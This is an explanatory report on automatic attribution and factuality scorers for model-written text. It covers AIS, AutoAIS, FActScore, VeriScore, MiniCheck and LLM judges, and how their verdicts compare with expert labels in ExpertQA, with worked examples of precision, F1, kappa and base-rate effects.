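# Automatic attribution and factuality metrics for generated text: agreement with expert judgement and the effect of fine-tuning

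## What is judged, and how agreement with experts is measured

Attribution and factuality metrics automatically check text written by language models. Chatbots and AI search engines often link to web pages as evidence for their answers. An attribution metric compares a statement in an answer with the linked page and outputs a verdict on whether the page supports it. A factuality metric outputs a verdict on whether the statement is true. Both are scorers, which can be anything from a word-matching formula to a large language model with a prompt.

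People can do the same checking, and researchers test scorers against human verdicts, but human checking is slow and expensive. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) hired annotators to check the answers of four AI search engines. Each answer with citations took about four minutes to check and cost a dollar. At that rate, testing ten versions of a system on a thousand questions each would cost $10,000 and take more than 600 hours, and doctors and lawyers charge much more than the $15 an hour those annotators earned. A scorer is a reasonable substitute only if its verdicts follow those of people who know the field. How closely the verdicts match depends partly on what exactly the scorer and the experts are judging, and partly on how agreement is measured.

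### The claim as the unit

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that a polished answer can mix supported, weakly supported and unsupported statements, which a single verdict on the whole answer cannot separate. For example, when Godbole and Jia (2025) need a verdict on a full response in *Verify with Caution*, they pass it only if every statement in it passes. Under this rule, an answer with one bad sentence in ten gets the same mark as one in which all ten are bad. Most researchers therefore judge each claim separately and then combine the verdicts.

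In practice a claim is usually a sentence, which is a compromise. The sentence "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims, each of which may have its own citation, and a citation at the end of a passage may cover the last sentence or the last three. Liu and colleagues chose sentences because linguists have no agreed definition of a claim. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA*, a dataset of expert verdicts on model-written answers, considered using smaller "atomic" facts but decided against it because experts' time was too expensive. They also found that the sentence-splitting software handled lists and tables poorly, which left some claims very long and hard to judge.

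Someone also has to decide which claims need a source. Liu and colleagues counted every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and excluded only things such as a chatbot's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. Malaviya and colleagues let the expert decide for each claim. The choice affects the final figure considerably. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) therefore reports both the share of linked claims that are supported and the share of all claims that are supported. If a report makes 50 claims, links 30 of them, and the links support 24, the first share is 80% and the second is 48%.

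### Support and truth

A claim can be true but unsupported by its cited source, or supported by that source but false. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) constructed a test case that asks which apostle had a thorn in his side. The answer, Paul, is correct, since the phrase comes from his second letter to the Corinthians. But the attribution fails because the citation leads to the Wikipedia article on Thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet, which has nothing about Paul.

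A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC technology podcast, published a post on his own website about a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that he had invented, with himself in first place. A day later, Google's AI summary listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and gave the victory as a reason, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times report. Anyone who checked the claim about his victory against the post would have to mark it as supported. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a reader who finds such a page through ordinary search can see whose page it is and suspect a bias.

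Judging whether a citation supports a claim requires different evidence from judging whether the claim is true. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports by AI systems, the checking prompt limits the citation verdict to sources that the report itself cited and forbids using extra sources to repair a failed citation. The verdict on fact may draw on everything the checker has collected. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a similar split, with one model comparing each answer with a known correct answer and another comparing each sentence with the cited text. The verdict on truth covered only the question asked, so any further facts in the answer were checked for support but not for truth.

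Many researchers deliberately study only attribution. Liu and colleagues argue that it is difficult to decide whether any but the simplest claims are true, whereas a sound citation lets readers check the source and judge for themselves. Researchers do not always keep attribution and truth distinct in the terms they use. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found no shared terminology. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, distinguish another property that is often also called attribution, namely whether a passage is on the right topic or is the one a sentence came from. A relevant passage can still lack the fact in question.

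### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of attribution, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Its core test is whether a speaker would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim.

The full definition has four conditions. The system must supply P, an identified part of a body of documents, along with s. A reader must be able to interpret s in its context. Spelled out in full, s must be a statement that stands on its own. A generic hearer must affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, that according to P, s. The middle two conditions cover sentences that depend on context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, a system might reply "he was 25 years old", which can't be checked by itself. In context,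 it means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the annotator checks this fuller statement against the source. If the source gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, the claim passes, because the definition allows simple reasoning such as subtraction.

Rashkin and colleagues split the annotator's work into two steps. The annotator first reads the claim without the source and decides whether its meaning is clear. The annotator then sees the source and decides whether it fully supports all of the information in the claim. The order matters because people who can see the source tend to forgive a vague sentence by filling in what it must have meant. In the second step, a small change of detail or missing context is enough for a "no".

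Some cases are still hard to judge. For example, a source might give the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim might be that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy. The definition leaves judges to decide, in part, how much background knowledge they may use, and experts bring more of it than other judges.

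AIS takes the source as given and leaves its quality to other measures. Germain's championship would pass.

### Labels, and the people who give them

AIS judgements are binary, while other schemes make finer distinctions. Liu and colleagues grade each citation as full, partial or no support, so a page that contradicts a claim and a page on another subject can both be labelled "no support". Yue and colleagues classify by type of error, using the labels attributable, contradictory and "extrapolatory", which means that the source lacks the information needed to decide. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses four labels: supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. ExpertQA labels attribution as complete, partial or missing, with a separate label for broken links, and rates factuality on a five-point scale: "definitely correct", "probably correct", "unsure", "likely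 incorrect" and "definitely incorrect".

Researchers usually reduce these labels to two classes before comparing scorers. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) did this to make seven datasets with different labels comparable. Some information is lost, because a claim with half its content in the source has to go in one class or the other. For factuality, Malaviya and colleagues count "definitely correct" and "probably correct" as true and everything else as not true, so an expert's "unsure" counts against the claim.

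Malaviya and colleagues define an expert as someone with formal education in a field and at least three years of work in it. Their experts wrote questions and then judged the answers to them. Liu and colleagues used crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates read a guidelines document and judged five trial answers, and those who did well joined the study. Liu and colleagues did not ask them what they knew about the subject. Rashkin and colleagues used nine full-time annotators trained for the task, five of whom judged each item. These annotators could set an item aside if its source required expert knowledge to understand.

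A careful crowd worker may judge attribution well, since the evidence is on the page, but would probably struggle to judge whether a claim about tumour staging is true. Expert time is scarce, though, which usually means fewer opinions per claim. Malaviya and colleagues did not collect several experts' verdicts on the same claim, so when a scorer's output differs from the label, it differs from one expert's judgement.

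### Counting agreement

Suppose an expert and a scorer each judge the same 100 claims (the numbers are invented).

| | Expert: supported | Expert: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: supported | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Scorer: unsupported | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The scorer and the expert agree on 81 claims. *Precision* is the share of the scorer's "supported" verdicts that the expert shares, 63 of 75, or 0.84. *Recall* is the share of the expert's supported claims that the scorer also marks as supported, 63 of 70, or 0.90. Both measure the scorer, but Liu and colleagues use similar terms to measure the answer. Their "citation recall" is the share of the answer's statements that its citations fully support, and their "citation precision" is the share of its citations that support the statements they are attached to.

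*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. For the table, it is (2 × 63) / (2 × 63 + 19) = 126/145, or 0.87, where 19 is the total of the two kinds of error. This formula does not include the 18 claims that both judges reject. If "unsupported" is the class to find, F1 is 36/55, or 0.65. *Macro-F1* is the average of these two F1 scores, 0.76.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the scorer's accuracy on each of the expert's classes. Here the scorer's accuracy is 0.90 on supported claims and 0.60 (18 of 30) on unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. Scorers that make different kinds of errors can get the same balanced accuracy. A stricter scorer with 0.60 on supported claims and 0.90 on unsupported ones would also get 0.75, but it would reject 28 of the 70 supported claims, while the first scorer accepts 12 of the 30 unsupported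 ones.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement expected by chance. The expert accepts 70% of claims and the scorer 75%. If both judged at random at those rates, they would both accept 52.5% of claims and both reject 7.5%, and so agree on 60%. Their observed agreement is 81%, which is 21 points above chance out of a possible 40, so kappa is 21/40, or about 0.53.

*AUROC* is used for scorers that output a number, such as 0.83, instead of a yes or no. It is the share of all possible pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim in which the supported claim has the higher score, with ties counting half. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, a scorer that gave every supported claim 0.3 and every unsupported claim 0.1 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, even though it would reject every claim at the common threshold of 0.5. For a scorer with only two outputs, like the one in the table, AUROC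 equals balanced accuracy.

### The base rate

The base rate, p, is the share of claims that the expert calls supported. In the table it is 0.7. Now replace the scorer with one that labels every claim supported without reading it. Its precision is p, because that is the share of its verdicts that happen to be right, and its recall is 1. The harmonic mean of the two is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

which is 0.82 when p = 0.7 and 0.89 when p = 0.8.

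| Measure, at p = 0.7 | Scorer in the table | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0 |

The two look close by F1 because F1, unlike the other measures, credits the blind scorer for the many claims it accepts correctly by default. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive the blind scorer's F1 as a special case of random acceptance. If *a* claims are supported, a proportion *p* of the total, and a scorer with no information accepts *c* claims at random, its expected F1 is 2cp/(a + c), which always rises with *c*. With 70 supported claims in 100, accepting 50 at random gives 0.58 and accepting all 100 gives 0.82. Lipton and colleagues also prove that when a scorer's outputs are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises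 F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. That threshold is never above 0.5, so tuning for F1 favours leniency.

A high F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. One remedy, used by Li and colleagues, is to build test sets with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims and report macro-F1. But some scores from a balanced test will not hold in real use, where the base rate may differ. The scorer in the table has a precision of 0.84 at a base rate of 0.7. If its accuracy on each class stayed the same, its precision would be 0.69 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.9. Its kappa would drop to 0.41 at a base rate of 0.9, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.75 at every base rate.

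### Single claims and whole systems

All these figures describe agreement on single claims, but developers often want to use a scorer to find out which of two systems makes fewer unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia test this separately, and the results can differ from those for single claims.

Suppose experts accept 80% of the claims from system A and 70% of those from system B. The scorer in the table accepts 90% of good claims and 40% of bad ones, so it would accept 80% of A's claims and 75% of B's. This preserves the order but halves the gap. The stricter scorer with the same balanced accuracy would accept 50% and 45%, which also preserves the order but gives B an error rate of 55%, compared with the experts' 30%. A scorer can therefore misjudge many claims and still rank systems correctly, provided its error rates on good and bad claims are the same for each system.

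That condition can easily fail. If system A paraphrases its sources more freely than B, the first scorer might accept only 80% of A's good claims. A's total would then fall to 72%, below B's.

With more than two systems, researchers use a rank correlation, usually *Kendall's tau*. It is the number of pairs of systems that the scorer and the experts order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. One reversed pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67 with four systems, which make six pairs, and to 0.33 with three systems. Godbole and Jia had at most six systems in each dataset, and they warn that correlations from so few are unreliable.

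## How the automatic scorers work

A claim from ExpertQA helps to compare the main kinds of scorer. GPT-4 wrote that to raise the pH of acidic water "you can add a base or alkaline compound", such as baking soda or calcium carbonate. A search program then found a source for the claim, a passage about swimming pools. According to the passage, pool custodians add acids or alkalis to change the pH, and sodium carbonate (soda ash) and sodium bicarbonate (baking soda) both raise it. Calcium carbonate does not appear in the excerpt that Malaviya and colleagues print, but the expert still marked the claim as completely supported. Malaviya and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge, since calcium carbonate is an alkali.

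### Similarity of words and meanings

The simplest scorers measure how similar the claim and the source are. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The pool claim has 25 distinct words and the excerpt has 30, with 13 in common, so the score is 13/42, or 0.31. Changing "calcium" to "sodium" would remove the mismatch but raise the score only to 0.32. If the claim said that these compounds *lower* the pH, it would contradict the source but still score 0.31, because the excerpt also contains "lower".

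Other scorers use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a small neural network produces from each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Unlike word matching, this method can treat "alkaline" and "alkalis" as related. But one list represents a whole text, so a single wrong detail may barely change it. Ding and colleagues tested two embedding scorers and a fixed blend of embedding similarity and word overlap.

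Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare texts one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. They tested the method on machine translations and image captions, which researchers usually score against a reference text. A language model called BERT gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. For each token in the claim, the scorer finds the most similar token in the source, and it then averages these best matches:

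P = (1/n) Σ_j max_i S_ij

Here n is the number of tokens in the claim, and S_ij is the cosine similarity between token i of the source and token j of the claim. The same calculation over the source's tokens gives a second average, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) adds a threshold to turn this score into a yes or no. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 scorers on 11 datasets, uses P alone because P did better in early trials. This suits attribution, since a long page contains plenty of material that doesn't belong in a short claim.

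In the pool claim, the best match for "calcium" is probably "sodium", another metal in a similar phrase. If their similarity were only 0.6 and the claim's other 27 words all had perfect matches, the average would still be 0.99. All of these scorers make the same mistake of treating resemblance to a claim as support for it.

### Entailment models and AutoAIS

Entailment models are meant to detect directly whether a source supports a claim. They perform natural language inference, predicting whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For attribution, the source is the premise, the claim is the hypothesis, and the score is the probability of entailment. The entailment model in *TRUE* is T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Adversarial NLI, a dataset written by people trying to fool earlier models. The model's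 average AUROC over nine of the datasets was 0.815, compared with 0.714 for BERTScore and 0.638 for simple word overlap.

AutoAIS puts such a model in the place of the human annotator in the "according to" test. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, describe a system that finds evidence for a text and then edits the text to agree with it. To measure the result, they first rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense by itself. They then compare the sentence with every snippet of evidence, keep the highest entailment probability, and average over sentences:

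AutoAIS(y, E) = average over s in y of [ max over e in E of NLI(e, s) ]

Here y is the text, s is one of its sentences, E is the set of at most five snippets, and e is one snippet. The text's score is the average of the best snippet scores for its sentences. For example, if a text has two sentences and their best snippets score 0.9 and 0.3, the text scores 0.6. Malaviya and colleagues instead use the TRUE model to give each claim a yes or no.

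The model classified the pool claim as unsupported because the source does not mention calcium carbonate. A claim counts as supported only if every part of it is in the source. The expert supplied the missing information from memory.

Long sources cause a different problem. Malaviya and colleagues ran the model with a limit of 512 tokens, which is roughly 400 English words and much shorter than many web pages. The usual remedy is to split the document d into chunks d_1, d_2 and so on, score the claim c against each chunk, and keep the highest score:

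A(d, c) = max over k of A(d_k, c)

The maximum score across chunks is used on the reasoning that one supporting passage is enough, but the evidence may be split between two chunks. In the pool source, the effect of alkalis on pH is described in one sentence and baking soda is mentioned in the next. If a split fell between them, neither chunk would support the whole claim, even if the model correctly treated calcium carbonate as an alkali. Taking the maximum also gives a long document more chances to pass by accident. If an irrelevant chunk has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold and the errors are independent, a document of 20 such chunks has a 33% chance of passing.

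To reduce the first problem, Malaviya and colleagues used a method from *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022). They split a long source into sentences, scored each one against the claim, and used the two that most strongly entailed it as the evidence. The model can then combine two facts from distant parts of a page. It will still fail if the claim needs three sentences, or if a necessary sentence scores low on its own.

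Evidence can also be spread over several sources. Another ExpertQA claim lists radiological signs of fetal death and cites one source for gas in the fetus and another for a sign called Deuel's halo. The expert accepted the claim, but AutoAIS rejected it. Neither excerpt covers both signs, so a scorer that checks one source at a time cannot find full support.

In an early report on AutoAIS, Gao and colleagues wrote that the TRUE model's scores correlate well with human attribution judgements, but scores can correlate well and still be too high or too low. When they compared three editing systems on three datasets, the automatic average after editing was higher than the human one in eight of the nine cases. The largest gap was 49.9% against 30.4%. The automatic and human scores ranked the three systems in the same order on two datasets and differed only on second place on the third. AutoAIS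 was mostly more lenient than the annotators here, whereas it was stricter than the expert on the pool claim.

### FActScore and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measure factuality, so their method looks for its own evidence and ignores any citations. They developed it on biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the trusted source. It has four steps:

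1. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains about 26 to 41 of them.
2. A search component finds Wikipedia passages relevant to each fact.
3. A second language model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". The verdict is whichever of the two words the model considers more probable.
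4. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts.

A system's FActScore is the average score of its responses, excluding refusals. It measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing very little. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. The assumptions are reasonable for birthplaces and film credits, but less so for contested questions in law or medicine.

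Malaviya and colleagues adapted the method to single claims. They search Google for each atomic fact, give the top three passages to GPT-3.5, average the verdicts, and count the claim as true if the average passes 0.5. The pool claim might yield four facts: alkaline compounds raise the pH of acidic water, baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, baking soda raises the pH, and calcium carbonate raises the pH. The cited passage doesn't mention the fourth, but a web search would probably find a page that confirms it. The claim would then correctly score 1 for truth, but the score wouldn't show whether the cited passage supports it.

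Averaging can hide errors. If the claim had named muriatic acid, which lowers the pH, instead of calcium carbonate, three of its four facts would still be true, so it would score 0.75 and pass the 0.5 threshold. That threshold is much more lenient than the standard for ExpertQA's experts, who had to judge whether *every word* of a claim was correct.

Min and colleagues reported an error below 2%, measured as the gap between the automatic and human averages for a whole system, but only with the best variant for each system. For biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people found 42.5% of facts supported, and the best variant estimated 41.1%. A variant that retrieved passages and then asked a version of the LLaMA model estimated 56.6%, which is further from the human figure than the 50% expected from coin flips. ChatGPT judged single facts better than LLaMA, but it erred mostly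 by accepting unsupported facts, so its averages for InstructGPT and ChatGPT biographies were too high. The best variant for those two systems made more mistakes on single facts than ChatGPT did, but they largely cancelled out in the average.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed which claims the method checks. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), FActScore and a later method, SAFE, try to verify everything in a response. This works for biographies, but many answers also contain opinions, examples and jokes. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, which gave that sentence extra weight in the score.

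VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns such as "he" with names. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a language model judges the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Three human raters preferred VeriScore's extracted claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

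VeriScore also takes into account how many supported claims a response contains. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the response and K is the median number of claims per response in that domain. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is the share of the response's claims that are supported. With K = 20, a response with nine supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 0.45 and a score of 0.6.

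VeriScore can miss a claim before it looks at any evidence, because its extractor is instructed to ignore advice. The pool claim reads a little like advice ("you can add"), and if the extractor skipped it, no later step could catch a mistake in it. The search step is weak too. When people judged 320 claims using the same kind of search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive, but VeriScore counts them as unsupported, so an "unsupported" verdict usually means that the search was inconclusive. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, a connection that none of the snippets mentioned.

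Researchers still use both methods. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5, but a better model does not lengthen the search snippets that VeriScore checks claims against. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) scored the same scientific paragraphs with both methods. They used the same claim extractor for both, but OpenFActScore checked the claims against a survey paper, while VeriScore checked them against Google results. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.22. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think the different evidence is the most likely reason, although the two formulas also treat short answers differently.

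### Trained checkers

Like an entailment model, a trained checker takes a document and a claim and returns a score. *MiniCheck* (2024) treats a score above 0.5 as meaning the document supports the claim, and uses the highest score if there are several documents.

The scorers differ in how they are trained. Standard entailment datasets do not reflect how complicated it is to check a language model's sentences, which often combine several facts and draw on scattered evidence. One example in *MiniCheck* is a summary of a broadcast interview. The summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert says he understands about the weather but that airlines should sort out their labour problems. The summary is therefore wrong about the weather, and a scorer can detect this only by checking each part against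 more than one line of the interview.

MiniCheck's training examples, some of which GPT-4 helped to write, require this kind of checking. The largest MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples, while an 11-billion-parameter entailment model from the TRUE researchers was trained on about 1.7 million. Checking a test set of 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

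The MiniCheck results also make FActScore's first step, splitting text into atomic facts, look less necessary. Splitting claims this way and requiring every fact to pass raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered the largest MiniCheck model's by 1.4. The splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive. Atomic facts may still help a search component find evidence, and unlike MiniCheck's single score, they show a reader which part of a sentence failed.

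A checker trained to examine each fact should be good at detecting that the pool source omits calcium carbonate, so it would probably reject the claim, as AutoAIS did. MiniCheck also assumes that one document can support the whole claim, so it too would have trouble with the two-source claim about fetal death.

### Language-model judges

An LLM judge can work from an instruction alone, without special training. Yue and colleagues, who call their approach AttrScore, prompt the model to act as an "Attribution Validator" and verify whether a reference supports an answer. The prompt defines the two types of error, contradictory and extrapolatory, then gives the question, the answer and the reference. The model replies with a label, sometimes with an explanation, and a short program extracts the label. In some tests the prompt also included three worked examples.

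The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a scorer's accuracy. Yue and colleagues tested ChatGPT with four prompts on the same examples from New Bing, Microsoft's AI search engine. Its accuracy was 45.1% with the prompt written for attribution and 61.7% with one that presented the task as natural language inference.

A large language model has almost certainly learned that calcium carbonate is a base. If the prompt allows common knowledge, the judge may therefore agree with the expert on the pool claim, but it should reject the claim if the prompt requires the reference to contain all the evidence. Background knowledge can also lead a judge to accept a claim because it is true, even though the source does not support it. Yue and colleagues suspected that this caused some of GPT-4's errors.

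AttrScore also gave early reason for optimism. In 2023, GPT-4 judged 242 New Bing examples with about 85% accuracy, although the paper's text also gives 81–83%. ChatGPT's accuracy was 55%. Yue and colleagues called the GPT-4 result promising but said it might still not be accurate enough for practical use. They also warned of a possible bias, because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4 and so the model was judging its own kind of writing. On test cases they had built from question-answering datasets, GPT-4's accuracy was only 56%.

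GPT-4 was weakest on contradictions, with an F1 of 45% for that class in the New Bing test. In about 31% of its errors, it missed a fine detail such as a date or a number. In another 22%, it misapplied the labels. For example, one answer stated that the publisher of the video game *GTA 6* had not announced a release date, and the reference also stated that there was no official confirmation. GPT-4 labelled the answer extrapolatory because the reference did not confirm an announcement. It also accepted an average salary of $131,930 when the reference gave $132,147. The annotators marked this as a contradiction, but a reader might well consider the figures close enough.

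LLM judges are also expensive and inconsistent. Ding and colleagues found that theirs cost about 100 times as much as the other scorers they compared, and that it sometimes gave a different verdict when rerun on the same input.

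## The case that scorers miss what experts accept and reject

The clearest evidence that scorers disagree with experts comes from ExpertQA (Malaviya et al., released in 2023 and presented at NAACL 2024), which tested AutoAIS and FActScore on claims that experts had judged. AutoAIS rejected most of the claims the experts considered fully supported, and FActScore detected very few of the claims the experts did not accept as true.

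### The questions, the answers and the labels

Malaviya and colleagues recruited roughly 500 experts through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All had the required three years' work in their field. Each wrote five questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about, at least two of which had to describe a scenario. They were asked to write technical questions that a single web page might not answer completely. One medical question describes a 48-year-old woman whose oesophageal cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, and asks for its stage and possible treatments. The dataset has 2,177 questions in 32 fields, from anthropology to visual arts.

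Six systems supplied the answers, one answer per question. They differ mainly in where their citations come from:

- GPT-4 alone wrote an answer and produced web addresses from memory. Many of the links were broken, so the dataset has only 174 of these answers.
- Bing Chat, Microsoft's commercial system, supplied 470.
- Two "retrieve-and-read" systems searched first and gave GPT-4 the passages to write from. One searched Google, and the other searched Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages.
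- Two "post-hoc" systems had GPT-4 write the answer without sources and then searched Google or Sphere for a passage to attach to each claim.

The experts then judged answers to their own questions, one sentence at a time. Answers averaged about six claims. For each claim, the expert recorded whether it helped answer the question, whether it needed a citation, whether the evidence supported it, whether the source was reliable and whether every word was correct. The expert then rewrote the claim to fix any problems. To judge correctness, experts could use their own knowledge, the cited evidence and brief web browsing, and the instructions asked them to spend no more than two or three minutes per claim.

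In many fields, experts rated over 85% of claims as probably or definitely correct, but across the dataset they rated only slightly more than half as definitely correct. Citation support was weaker, and 35% of the claims that needed a citation in medicine and 31% in law lacked full support.

Malaviya and colleagues checked the experts' labels themselves in engineering and medicine, their own fields of expertise. For 60 questions from each field, they recorded whether they agreed with the expert's label on each claim. Agreement was above 85% for most of the labels. This is a fairly weak test, because people who start from an existing label probably agree with it more often than they would if they judged the claim afresh. It also leaves the other 30 fields unchecked.

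### AutoAIS rejects most of what experts accept

The AutoAIS results below are for the entailment model from *TRUE*, with no training on ExpertQA. A "positive" is a claim that the expert marked as completely supported.

| System that wrote the answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Retrieve-and-read, Sphere | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
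| Retrieve-and-read, Google | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Post-hoc, Sphere | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Post-hoc, Google | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Of every 100 claims that experts considered fully supported, AutoAIS accepted 38 and rejected 62. It also accepted about five claims that the experts did not consider fully supported. Its acceptances are therefore fairly trustworthy, but its rejections are a poor guide to what an expert would decide.

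AutoAIS's recall is stronger evidence against it than its F1 of 0.53, because the recall is low and varies so much between systems. The F1 is less informative because a scorer that accepts every claim would also reach 0.53 if 36% of claims were supported. In medicine and law, where about two-thirds of the claims that needed a citation had full support, that scorer's F1 would be about 0.8.

Recall is highest for the retrieve-and-read systems, probably because GPT-4 had the passages in its prompt when it wrote those answers and stayed close to their wording. A post-hoc system finds passages after the answer is written, so a passage may make the same point as a claim in different words and leave out one of the claim's examples. An expert can see that the point is the same, but an entailment model is trained to look for every detail.

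Experts also judged post-hoc citations to be worse. The search often lacks context, as when a claim about "targeted therapies" for a tumour does not mention the breast cancer in the question. But recall counts only claims that experts found fully supported, so bad citations cannot explain the low recall.

AutoAIS's error rate varies so much between systems that its rankings are unreliable and would seriously mislead a developer choosing between them. Malaviya and colleagues averaged AutoAIS scores over claims that needed a citation and that the expert had judged fully supported. A scorer that agreed with the experts would give every system 1 on these claims. AutoAIS gave the Google retrieve-and-read system 0.778 and the Google post-hoc system 0.241, so the first appeared to cite about three times as well as the second.

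The figures for GPT-4 alone rest on only 149 claims that experts judged both to need a citation and to have full support, compared with 1,500 for the Google post-hoc system. Page length may also have lowered some of the scores. When an answer gave only a web address, the expert opened the page and could search it for keywords, but AutoAIS reduces a long source to two sentences before checking whether it supports the claim.

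### What the experts added to the sources

Malaviya and colleagues present the swimming-pool and fetal-death claims as examples of two typical errors, one involving background knowledge and the other involving evidence spread across sources. AutoAIS was too strict in both cases, which fits its high precision and low recall.

In both cases, the experts were following guidelines, which told them that a source need not state certain common-sense facts and that they should judge several sources together. AutoAIS had no equivalent of either rule. The first is particularly hard to automate because common sense varies by profession. A chemist may consider it obvious that calcium carbonate raises pH, while a lawyer would have to look it up. If experts judge support partly by what people in their field already know, a scorer that only compares two texts lacks some of the information the experts used.

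The scorer might still have rejected the fetal-death claim if given both sources at once, because the claim mentions gas "in the portal and umbilical vessels" as well as in the fetus, and the printed excerpt mentions only gas in the fetus. The expert may have found the rest elsewhere in the source or already known it. Claims with several sources were especially common in answers from Bing Chat and the retrieve-and-read systems. Since the retrieve-and-read systems also had the highest recall, evidence spread across several sources is probably not the main reason AutoAIS rejected so many claims.

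Experts could also see the question and the whole answer. The study's instructions include a legal answer about whether a court can consider illegally obtained evidence. One of its sentences begins "This statement has been reaffirmed in" and then names two cases. An expert can find that statement in the previous sentence, but a scorer that receives only the claim and the sources cannot.

The same sentence contains a mistake that a scorer could easily miss. It lists *United States v. Havens* and "446 US 620 United States v. J Havens" as two decisions, but the second is the same case with its law-report reference in front. Both links lead to the ruling, so each half of the sentence appears to have a source. A lawyer would probably notice that the court had reaffirmed the point only once.

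### FActScore misses most false claims

FActScore's results look much better at first. Malaviya and colleagues report an F1 of 0.844 overall, with 0.915 on the claims that experts considered true and 0.119 on the others. (The others include claims that the expert was unsure about, but "false" will do as a short name for them here.)

The two class scores are enough to work out how often FActScore was right. Let t be the share of all claims that it correctly called true, f the share that it correctly called false, and e the share that it got wrong. Then

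2t / (2t + e) = 0.915, so t = 5.38e

2f / (2f + e) = 0.119, so f = 0.07e

The three shares add up to 1, which gives e = 0.155 (claims FActScore got wrong), t = 0.835 (true claims it got right) and f = 0.01 (false claims it got right). FActScore was therefore right on about 84.5% of claims. This matches the reported overall score, so "overall F1" here is accuracy. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from true claims.

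The scores do not show how many of FActScore's errors were false claims it accepted and how many were true claims it rejected, because that depends on the base rate. The table gives both counts for 1,000 claims at two plausible base rates, 85% and 90%.

| | 85% true | 90% true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 835 | 835 |
| True claims rejected | 15 | 65 |
| False claims accepted | 140 | 90 |
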